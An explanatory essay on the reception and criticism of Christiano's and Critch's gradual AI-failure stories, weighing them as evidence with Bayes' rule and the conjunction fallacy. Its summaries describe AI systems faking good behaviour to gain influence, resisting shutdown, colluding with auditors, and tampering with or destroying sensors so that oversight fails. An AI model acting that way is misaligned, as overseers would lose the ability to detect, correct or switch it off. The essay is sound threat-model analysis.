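# Gradual AI-failure scenarios as evidence for risk: reception and criticism

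## The failure stories of 2019 to 2021

A gradual-failure story describes people losing control of the future bit by bit to many AI systems, rather than in a sudden takeover by a single one. Three influential ones appeared between March 2019 and April 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when the first came out, wrote two of them, and Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wrote the other. All three were posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where people debate the risks of advanced AI, and many readers there took them as descriptions of a catastrophe that doesn't require a lone rogue superintelligence. How strongly the stories support expecting such a catastrophe depends on a chain of claims that they largely share.

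### Measures, goals and alignment

Nobody can measure public safety directly, so governments count reported crimes. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it hard. A police chief ordered to lower the count can prevent crimes or have fewer of them recorded, and the second is often easier.

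Something like this happened in England and Wales. HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), the police inspectorate's audit of all 43 forces, found that officers failed to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. For violence against the person, the figure was 33 percent. Some forces accepted that a culture of chasing targets had distorted their recording decisions. But the case only partly illustrates Goodhart's law, because the inspectors found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation and blamed most of the failure on weak leadership and supervision and on officers who did not know the rules.

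In *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) says it removed the figures' National Statistics accreditation in 2014. Ten years later, Humpherson reported on the regulator's behalf, in the letter *Ed Humpherson to Jon Simmons*, that police forces had since made significant improvements. People noticed that a measure had gone wrong and partly fixed it, which Christiano grants they can do for a while.

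Proxies matter in AI because engineers don't write out the behavior they want from a machine-learning system. They choose a score as a proxy for it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system by trial and error until it scores well. A system has intent alignment when it is trying to do what its operators want. This definition covers the system's aim but not its skill, so an intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and a very competent one can fail the definition because it pursues the score or some other goal instead.

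An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The first of the stories depends on the second part of that definition. Humanity can survive, and even be rich, but no longer have a say in what happens next.

### The 2019 essay

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two ways AI could lead to disaster, both of which assume that AI spreads widely through society before anything goes irreparably wrong. He writes that failure will probably not look like the familiar image of a single malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. If progress were fast enough, though, he would expect something closer to that image, with much the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

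Part I, the measured-goals scenario, begins with the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or can build a model of his behavior and use it to find actions that will win his vote. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't use these methods, because no quick test can score whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Christiano adds that it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live a good life, and easier to increase a person's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Machine learning widens these gaps because it can search enormous numbers of possible strategies,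 but only when something can score the results.

From this he draws a conclusion about who steers. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have real power over where society goes. As reasoning honed by trial and error outstrips theirs, that power wanes, and optimization for easily measured goals sets the course. People will try to harness the new force by building proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies come apart:

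- Corporations deliver value to consumers as profit measures it. Eventually the profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in these ever more profitable companies and try to use the proceeds to affect the world. They end up among advisors who manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect.
- Law enforcement drives down complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, in the end by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
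- Legislation comes to look as if it addresses real problems, because the process that produces it has undermined the public's ability to perceive problems at all.

At first, people recognize the trouble, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation and abuse. But as the system grows more complex, repairing it eventually becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then use trial and error for the repairs as well, which means choosing a measurable objective for them, perhaps one with a longer time horizon, and this recreates the original problem at a higher level. In the last stage, large-scale attempts at a fix meet opposition from millions of optimizers pursuing their simple goals.

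Christiano doubts that there would be any clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense of it, and movements for reform push in poorly chosen directions. Some states do put on the brakes, and they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is honestly divided, because people really are getting richer for a while, and because what is going on resembles corporate lobbying and other ordinary failures of human institutions. He calls this "going out with a whimper". By its end human values are one force among many in the world, and not an especially strong one. (Readers have since disagreed about what sort of AI systems this part describes.)

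Part II, the influence-seeking scenario, works differently. Training searches through many policies, or ways of turning situations into actions, and keeps those that score well. Once it reaches policies that include a good understanding of the world, any policy that aims at influence for its own sake will also score well, since scoring well is how a system comes to be trusted and used. Christiano says he does not know how often training would find such policies. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training works by small changes to policies that already do well, so it might settle on roughly the right behavior before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain influence by doing what its makers want. He judges it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible,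 though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

Influence-seeking behavior is hard to remove once an AI system has it. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved is the best way to gain influence, and careless testing makes the problem worse. Christiano compares efforts to suppress this behavior to an immune system, which works only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. When AI outgrows human understanding, people have to automate the immune system too, and its components then come from the same kind of search that produced the influence-seeking behavior.

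At first the influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated corporation absconds with its money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People broadly understand the danger but cannot pin down its size, and precautions are expensive. If they stop the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt them to act. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes a few systems into conditions unlike those of their training, their failures cause others, and the breakdown spreads. On Christiano's account, this differs from an ordinary disaster because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking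 systems that people can probably no longer get rid of. He also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders one day issue an order and it has no effect.

### The production web

Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has many powerful actors (hence "multipolar") and no villain. It opens with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Technology companies use it to build assistants for managers, who discover that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that hold back start falling behind their competitors, so automation spreads through almost every industry and sometimes extends to the chief executive's job. The most automated firms negotiate and trade fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form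 a production web that can run without outside input. Within a few years, most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

Each company in the web is, loosely speaking, maximizing production in its sector. Its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that engineers tuned for productive business practice early in the boom. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. The firms stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, and settle their accounts in digital currencies, so regulators have no paper trail to audit. The firms are also hard to take to court, because antitrust law is based on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are collectively certain of the answer, the facilities are too well defended, and too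 entangled with basic human needs, to switch off. The web then uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand fuller reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or become insignificant. A much faster version goes from five automated trading organizations to factories that build factories in little more than a year. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls what persists a robust agent-agnostic process, in this case competitive pressure to produce. His everyday example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others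 carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

Critch puts more emphasis on competitive pressure than the 2019 essay, which gives it only a few sentences. If he is right, aligning or shutting down a particular company or AI system would not be enough, since another would take over its role. He recommends work on both the terms of the competition and the individual systems, and regards the two as complementary.

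### The sensor story

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), appeared about a week later. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. The title refers to the distinction between outer and inner alignment failures. In an outer failure, people train a system on the wrong objective; in an inner failure, the system ends up pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on. Part II of the 2019 essay is about inner failure. In the 2021 story, Christiano mostly sets that problem aside and supposes that the systems faithfully aim at outcomes people will judge to be good.

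He also makes society fairly competent. AI runs factories, designs robots, picks investments and advises the Pentagon on drones. Before long nobody can assess a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people judge by results: account balances go up, products sell, and American cities come through war games unharmed. Some things still go wrong. A financial advisor puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter without any corresponding revenue. In one exercise, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications and everything looks fine from outside.

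People fix each of these, and the fixes work. Training now heavily penalizes a system for any fraud that comes to light later. Other auditors check the auditors, and a hundred other cameras can catch an attempt to tamper with one. When drones start to steal, kidnap and extort untraceably, new rules and surveillance make the attacks traceable, and cities are safe again. But the systems learn from this to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as bad. As long as people, helped by sensors, can understand enough of what is happening, this amounts to avoiding what is bad. As machines increasingly build the sensors, maintain the records and investigate the complaints, it no longer does, and no report shows the change. Watchdog systems don't help by then, because some always report that all is well, and others, trained to be skeptical, always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate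 in terms a human would follow.

At the end of the story, the methods for detecting problems fail completely. AI systems exploit weaknesses in the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centers, and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Experts are not especially surprised, and they cannot name a moment when better information would have prevented the disaster.

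The 2019 essay outlines the same idea in its passage on repairs that need repairing. The sensor story gives specific cases. It also rules out inattention as an easy explanation, because the people in it spot the early failures and spend heavily on oversight, but still lose.

### What the authors set out to do

Neither author was trying to prove that any of this will probably happen. Christiano introduces the two parts of the 2019 essay as the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, and he does not try to show that they will fail. He adds that none of the concerns is new, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, an average that includes the worlds where alignment succeeds. He would put the loss close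 to 100 percent if he were told for certain that people had botched alignment as badly as possible, which is the kind of world the stories describe.

He hedges the sensor story still more. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society copes better, and the outcome is worse, and he puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He calls it an informal entry in a long series of gradually improving stories, and wants to keep examining the parts that don't make sense. The story leaves out, he acknowledges, the huge effort, much of it by AI assistants, that would be going into alignment at the time. He also suspects that real institutions would be less unified, so fraud and theft by AI systems might wreck things much earlier. He guesses that getting from a "kind-of-weird world" to the end of the process would take 3 to 30 years, and sets the story near the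 short end. A much slower course would, he thinks, be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

Critch wanted to turn researchers' attention towards processes that no single agent controls. He deliberately presents problems before solutions, on the grounds that bad things can happen whether or not anyone knows how to stop them, though he thinks these problems are tractable. He concludes that at least a few such processes *could* threaten humanity's existence. Critch and Krueger had made the same reservation explicit in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), writing in the preface that their primary goal was not to make the case for existential risk from AI "as a likely eventuality". *ARCHES* set out 29 directions for technical research and included the economic displacement of humans among the hazardous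 conditions it considered.

### The argument in five steps

A reader who wants to treat the stories as evidence therefore has to extract the argument from the plots. Without the characters and the drones, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones.
2. People hand over the steering of firms, governments and armies to systems selected on proxies.
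3. People fail to detect the divergence between proxy and goal, or fail to repair it.
4. Competition and institutions do not stop the process.
5. The loss of control becomes permanent.

The conclusion needs all five, but the stories do not support them equally. In the table, "sketched" means that the author gives a reason or an example but does not work out a mechanism.

| Step | Measured-goals scenario | Influence-seeking scenario | Production web | Sensor story |
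|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable goals gain | Spelled out | Not needed | Assumed | Sketched |
| 2. People hand over steering | Sketched | Assumed | Spelled out | Spelled out |
| 3. Detection or repair fails | Spelled out | Spelled out | Sketched | Spelled out |
| 4. Competition and institutions do not help | Sketched | Sketched | Spelled out | Sketched |
| 5. The loss is permanent | Assumed | Spelled out | Sketched | Sketched |

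The influence-seeking scenario fits the scheme least well. It does not need the first step, because training could happen to produce a system that seeks influence even if its makers had chosen an excellent measure. Christiano instead needs to claim that influence-seeking policies are common and capable enough to survive selection. He also says the most about permanence in this scenario, since the surviving systems can resist any recovery. In Part I he simply states that people "ultimately lose any real ability" to influence where society is going.

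Critch largely takes the first step for granted. He says that the companies' real objectives are opaque and diverge from human welfare, but he doesn't explain how a firm that starts out serving its owners comes to have such an objective. He concentrates on the handover and the competition that drives it. For the third step, he describes the missing paper trail and the ill-fitting legal standard, but the people in his story do eventually find out, too late to save themselves. The sensor story is almost entirely about detection. Competition is in the background, as the fear of falling behind China, and the treaties and regulations that people adopt seem to work by every measure they have. Christiano also assumes that years of alignment research, with powerful AI assistance, never produce a system that would just tell people what is going on.

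## What a story can show, and the charge of vagueness

People use stories in three ways when they argue about risk. They show that an outcome is possible by describing a route to it that is consistent with what is known. They describe what a failure would be like if it happened. Sometimes they also offer the story as a reason to think the failure is more likely. Readers easily confuse these uses because following a catastrophe from start to finish tends to leave them more worried, whatever the author intended.

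In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano confirmed to Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, that the post was mostly descriptive. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also expected the typical failure to be a near miss, in which people had at least learned to prevent the crudest misbehavior, such as AI systems killing people or tampering with the cameras. That helps explain the undramatic tone of Part I. He left out aggravating factors such as war, very sudden progress and plain negligence so that readers who doubted those would not treat their doubt as an objection to the whole risk.

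A description of this kind can be accurate without showing how likely failure is. A medical textbook may explain exactly how rabies kills an untreated patient, but its readers still won't know how likely anyone is to catch it.

### When a story should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

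Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that the spread of AI will end in a gradual catastrophe. A thoughtful author then publishes a story of such a catastrophe, and informed readers find no fatal gap in it. If the hypothesis is true, somebody would almost certainly manage to write that story, say with 95 percent probability. If it is false, a good writer could probably still do it, say with 80 percent probability, because plenty of things that never happen make coherent stories. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises the reader's estimate from 10 percent to just under 12 percent.

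Suppose instead that an author would succeed in writing such a story only 20 percent of the time when the catastrophe it describes isn't coming. The ratio is then 4.75, and the same reader should raise their estimate to 35 percent. The table gives both cases for three starting estimates.

| Estimate before the story | After a story that is easy to write even if false (95% v 80%) | After a story that is hard to write if false (95% v 20%) |
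|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 54% | 83% |

A story's value as evidence depends almost entirely on how hard it would have been to write if it were wrong. Readers rarely see the drafts that failed, because authors don't publish them, and this makes the published story weaker evidence. Vagueness weakens it too. If the author never specifies which systems fail, or why nobody can switch them off, critics have nothing to find wrong, and the story passes inspection about as often when it is false as when it is true.

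Showing that something is possible can also raise a reader's estimate of its probability, but only if the reader doubted that it was possible. A reader might think there is a 20 percent chance that a gradual route to disaster exists, and a 10 percent chance that humanity takes it if it does. Their estimate is then 2 percent. If a story convinces them that the route exists, their estimate rises to 10 percent. Someone who already took the route for granted starts at 10 percent and stays there.

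The best case for stories is that writing one tests an argument. The blogger Violet Hour makes this case in *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann on how misaligned goals might arise in deep learning. Theoretical economists often put a simple vignette beside a model to help readers see what each part of the model represents in the world, and Violet Hour wanted the same for AI risk. The review therefore describes two futures. In the first, AI systems take over data entry, then customer support, then most coding, and try to make Walmart profitable in roughly the way a human manager would. In the second, which Violet Hour does not present as the most likely future, a similar start leads by about 2030 to an economy of AI-run firms, some of them resembling the East India Company, that people can no longer influence. Comparing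 the two showed that they diverge only if the systems' goals become much broader in scope, and Violet Hour found no convincing account in the paper of why they would.

Christiano had a similar hope for his own stories. He wrote in the preface to *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that he thought it very plausible his views on alignment would change as he worked through concrete cases.

### Detail and probability

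A story has to be detailed before anyone can test it, but every detail makes it less likely to come true. Under the conjunction rule, events A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because A happens whenever both do. Christiano's remark that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely is an application of this rule.

The joint probability falls quickly as conditions are added. Christiano placed the sensor story at the 10th to 20th percentile for each of alignment, society and outcome. If these were independent, the chance of a future at least that extreme in all three respects would be between 0.1³ and 0.2³, or 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125. He also says that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in the story. Counting that as a fourth axis with the same percentile range lowers the chance to between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 600.

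These products are not an upper limit on the chance of gradual failure. The axes aren't independent. Harder alignment raises the joint probability by making a bad ending more likely, and a more competent society lowers it by making one less likely. More importantly, Christiano didn't need the unlikely settings to get a disaster. They isolate one difficulty, and several changes that make the story more realistic also make its people fail sooner.

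Christiano sketches some of these variants at the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. A system might care only about the data that enters its own training process, so it would need to seize its own hardware but not the world's sensors. Or it might have some unrelated goal and perform well in training to gain power later. He expects both variants to produce broadly similar stories, usually with an earlier failure, though he thinks they would give engineers more possible technical solutions.

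The relevant probability is therefore that *some* story of this type comes true. Fifty mutually exclusive stories, each with a 1 in 500 chance, would have a total probability of 10 percent. Wei Dai argued similarly in 2019 that there are many separate routes to an AI disaster and that even a story as broad as Christiano's might not cover most of the probability. He listed five other routes, including AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane, and AI-run companies that merge until one system runs a whole economy. He also worried that readers would fixate on a single vivid story and mistake it for the main danger.

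But nobody has drawn up the list of fifty, and the combined probability of its stories would be limited by any step they share. The four scenarios of 2019 to 2021 all require that people fail to detect the problem or fail to repair it. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the combined probability of all stories that depend on it can't exceed 10 percent, however many there are. Adding variants helps against the objection that one plot is too specific, but it doesn't make the shared step more likely.

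### What detailed scenarios do to people's judgement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people regularly break the conjunction rule (two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone) when the extra detail supplies a cause. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, over three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

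Other questions produced smaller gaps. Forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a drop that large makes people think of prices anyway. In a group of 245 students at the University of British Columbia, students gave an average probability of 2.2 percent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

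The forecasters' answers can be defended. Different people answered the two versions, and those who read about Poland learned that somebody thought an invasion worth asking about. If they hadn't considered an invasion before, it was reasonable for them to give a higher estimate, and the mistake was the other group's failure to think of one. This interpretation is the most favorable to AI failure stories, because it would mean that readers mainly learn from them about routes to failure they had missed.

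It can't explain everything, though. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Every student saw both options, and 58 percent wrongly chose the second. In another group, the question gave the age of a different man, which didn't help explain the heart attack, and 29 percent made the same mistake. Much of the error came from the causal link between age and heart attacks, and failure stories contain a long series of such links.

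Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, applied this to writing about the future in *Burdensome Details*. He suggested that futurists could write very detailed and plausible histories, and that an audience might accept many unsupported claims because a few claims in the middle sounded solid.

Expertise may not stop people from overestimating the probability of scenarios they have imagined. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years scoring political forecasts, had experts imagine many scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarized the results, from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes summed to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards the average total for Canada was 158 percent. Experts had also raised their estimates for things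 that did not happen, so their accuracy got worse. The exercise most affected specialists in the topic who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters. Foxes usually do better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, but here hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd hypotheticals.

Discovering a new route to an outcome can be a good reason to raise its probability, but the probabilities of the other outcomes must then fall by the same amount. Here the total was 158 points, 58 too many, so the charitable explanation fails. Someone who reads the sensor story and raises their estimate of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent has to take those ten points from the futures in which nothing irreversible happens. This is difficult because people seldom describe those futures in comparable detail, though Violet Hour's account of a moderately ambitious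 AI manager at Walmart is an exception.

None of these experiments involved AI, and researchers who know about the conjunction fallacy may correct for it. Scenarios can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios favors an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. If Wei Dai is right about the number of separate routes, a reader who judges the risk by one story could underestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

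### The charge of vagueness

Several of Christiano's readers nevertheless wanted more detail. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, went back to *What failure looks like* to quote the examples of influence-seeking systems he remembered in it, but on a close rereading he found it all very vague. In one passage, a few automated systems go wrong after a local shock, and others follow. Ngo couldn't tell from it what the systems would actually be doing, or how a shock that people could recover from differs from one they couldn't. He also couldn't tell whether AI systems would need control of the armed forces to make the damage permanent or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He therefore lowered his credence in the scenario.

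Ngo was right to give Christiano's essay less credit once he saw how vague it was, even though a vague scenario covers more possible futures than a precise one and so ought to be more probable. He had apparently been giving the essay credit for details that were not in it. He had treated it as a story that could have failed inspection and had passed, which belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and then found little in it to inspect. This does not mean that he should have become less worried about AI generally. In an earlier exchange under the essay, Wei Dai had asked whether he doubted that things would turn out badly, or only that they would turn out badly in this way, and Ngo answered that it was mostly the latter. He thought the outcome would depend on matters the essay leaves open, such as the balance between attack and defense, what share of the powerful systems were mostly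 aligned, and how those systems governed themselves.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected to the ending. He argued that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into picturing a future without robot armies, although AI systems in these scenarios end up with military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. He cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews wrote that the first scenario envisions human irrelevance and not exactly extinction. In Matthews's version of the second, highly persuasive machines survive a breakdown of society and keep giving advice that some people follow. Matthews had taken "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions, whereas Christiano regarded control of the military as a central example of it. Christiano agreed that Matthews had this wrong and that his own word choice was probably to blame. He also accepted that "lots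 of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

He also conceded that Part I is misleading because it covers only the last period in which people could have done something to avoid disaster, and to an onlooker that period might be short. If a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a star) exists in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He expected an outright takeover by AI to follow, perhaps within about a year. He therefore did not have a long, comfortable decline in mind, although that is a correct reading of the words "going out with a whimper".

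Other readers were just as divided. In a LessWrong discussion in December 2019, one commenter pictured a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little say over the future. The commenter had asked about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared this picture. They found Part I convincing, but as a description of a world that was worse to live in from moment to moment. It is hard to tell what a story has convinced readers of when they disagree about how it ends.

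The phrase "losing control of the future" has a similar problem. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, points out in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity never had such control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states and stricter hierarchies would follow. He offers three sharper versions of the worry. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take charge by coordinating. All three could happen even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend, so a story might end in "loss of control" without a failure of alignment. One reply to Garfinkel was that misaligned AI threatens the *potential* for control, which people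 can lose without ever having used it. That reply fits the definition of existential catastrophe better than Christiano's own wording, which describes people losing an ability they now have to influence society's course.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asked in a comment on *What failure looks like* whether it described a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought civilization had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything it can't measure over a short period, and that machine learning had made a bad situation much worse. For Part II, he pointed to algorithms, corporations and ideas that gain influence because people back whatever is already gaining it. Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, drew a more skeptical conclusion from the same resemblance to the present. He argued that organizations have always optimized for what is easy to measure,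 and have usually kept influence-seekers in check to some degree. He thought AI might make these problems better or worse, and suggested it might be best to give up tales of doom altogether.

If Mowshowitz is right about the present, his examples are still only weak evidence for the essay's scenario, because they would also exist in a world where organizations get by with bad measures for another thousand years. The essay needs something that distinguishes the two worlds. Christiano replied to Baumann that "machine learning" largely refers to a few techniques that try many things and do more of what works, and that these techniques favor goals whose success can be measured quickly. He granted that this was not a necessary feature of AI.

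A critical LessWrong post, which started the discussion of December 2019, raised three objections to Part I, though its author considered none of them decisive. The first was that people usually explore the limits of a new tool by trying it out, and seldom do large-scale harm in the process. The author's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems, and later tried to use it to plan his own meals. The computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he used common sense instead. The second objection was that Part I ought to become visible gradually, well before AI matches human abilities, and that no sign of it was apparent at the end of the 2010s.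 Third, the author asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement, since deep learning was also poor at problems with little data and at working out causes, and one could make up a story of things going wrong for each of those weaknesses.

Commenters replied that Dantzig could read the computer's advice and ignore it, while a system that acts for itself may do something unexpected before anyone looks. One commenter expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses in time, which would leave measurement as the one most likely to last. The same person thought Part I applied only once AI was responsible for more than about 90 percent of the economy, and so expected no close historical precedent. That is a fair defense against the vinegar example, but if the trouble begins only at that point, quiet decades beforehand are no evidence against the story, and minor scandals are not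 much evidence for it. The essay gives no such threshold, so readers have to supply one before they can judge whether the second objection succeeds.

### Which systems Part I is about

The longest dispute over interpretation began early in 2021, before Critch's story and the sensor story appeared. Ngo took Part I to be about narrow AI tools, meaning systems that are not agents, are trained on measures such as quarterly profit, and are adopted by firms under competitive pressure. He thought the claim that such tools would bring about a slow catastrophe was highly exceptional and needed equally exceptional evidence. He counted only half a blog post by Christiano and one further investigation by Sam Clarke. He could not see what justified the people who found the argument compelling, unless they had seen significant evidence in private.

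He meant Clarke's investigation in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. Clarke did about 70 hours of focused work to clarify an essay that takes about ten minutes to read, and thanked eleven people for their conversations and feedback.

Ngo based his demand on two ordinary expectations about new technology. The first is that its benefits usually outweigh its harms by a good margin. The second, which he called less reliable, is that people tend to stop uses that are bad for humanity. He also disputed particular steps, including whether people would fail to notice and whether competition would leave them no choice.

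Christiano answered that he had intended no such distinction and had written nothing about narrowness or agency. He said the systems in both parts understand the world in detail, and the trial and error is done by people, who choose systems by their results without understanding how they work. In Part I the systems keep pursuing something close to what people measured, while in Part II they pursue something else. He expected reality to be a mixture. Ngo then added a note to his post saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed the section.

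The misreading was easy to make because Christiano first mentions systems with a detailed understanding of the world in Part II, after he has described the slow catastrophe, so a reader could well conclude that the systems in Part I lack it. If Part I described a separate danger, as Ngo thought, a person already worried about misaligned agents would have to add it to their estimate of the total risk. Christiano's correction means that the two dangers largely overlap, so treating them as independent reasons for concern counts some of the same probability twice. In a later remark, which a reader quoted under *What failure looks like*, he goes further and says he considers the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" to be a subset or a framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he also sees as the main way the problem gets locked in.

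Correcting the reading did not supply evidence, and Ngo still wanted a reason to think that AI's harm would exceed the help it gives to human reasoning. He remarked that someone could have written a similar warning centuries ago about machines and human muscle. Christiano replied that he was not weighing harms against benefits. He argued that human reasoning has so far been more or less the only thing steering the future, and that people can become much richer while their share of the steering shrinks. Engines are equally useful for different long-term purposes, but automated reasoning might better serve some purposes, particularly those that grow naturally out of what people trained it on. This is a good reason to doubt that the record of past technologies settles the matter, but not a reason to expect catastrophe. The size of the bias Christiano describes depends on how real systems generalize,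 which remains an open question.

### What the 2021 stories added

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, almost completely answers Shulman's objection. It ends with humanity dead or totally disempowered, so no reader could think the danger was bad advice. Critch's story ends just as plainly, with extinction. Both authors also name industries and institutions and put events in order, so critics can point to the sentence where they think the plot becomes implausible.

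The new stories do less to answer Ngo's questions. He had asked about Part II, in which influence-seeking systems turn on their owners, and neither story is mainly about that. The sensor story partly avoids his question about cooperation, because its systems all have similar aims (no reports of trouble) and can act toward them without conspiring. But Christiano moves from elaborate, working oversight to its complete breakdown in one short paragraph. He lists what the machines do without explaining why it happens then, or why the many systems that other people trained to catch such actions all miss them at once. Critch likewise doesn't explain where his companies' destructive goals come from. Both stories add the most detail to the stages that readers were already willing to accept.

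The sensor story is also hard to test. Its early part, with its frauds and successful repairs, is specific enough to check against events, but a future in which repairs keep working forever would begin the same way. In Christiano's plot, the two futures diverge only when people can no longer understand their instruments' readings, and from then on the readings look fine in both. A run of visible failures followed by successful fixes is therefore almost equally likely in both futures. A better sign would be whether the people who investigate a problem can still follow the explanation themselves or have to trust another system's conclusion. Christiano includes that stage, when the watchdogs can no longer demonstrate what they are warning about, and it is probably the most testable part of the story.

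### Worry about risks that are hard to analyze

Garfinkel suggests why concern about AI might persist whether or not the arguments for it are good. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they may sensibly give it roughly a 10 percent chance of ending in existential disaster by default. If they could then study it until everything was clear, there would be about a 90 percent chance that they would become less worried. They can do this for some risks, such as climate change, where researchers have models with a decent record and evidence from past changes in temperature. For misaligned AI, he writes, people rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments in ambiguous terms, and the behavior of present systems, which may differ greatly from later ones.

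Suppose there are ten such risks, each starting at 10 percent, and that nine would prove harmless and one deadly if people understood them clearly. People can study only five of them, and their worry about most of those falls to almost nothing. The other five stay at 10 percent because nobody can analyze them, so they fill most of the top places on a list of concerns. According to Garfinkel, Toby Ord, who ranks existential risks in his book *The Precipice*, acknowledges that the case for AI risk is the most speculative of the major ones he discusses.

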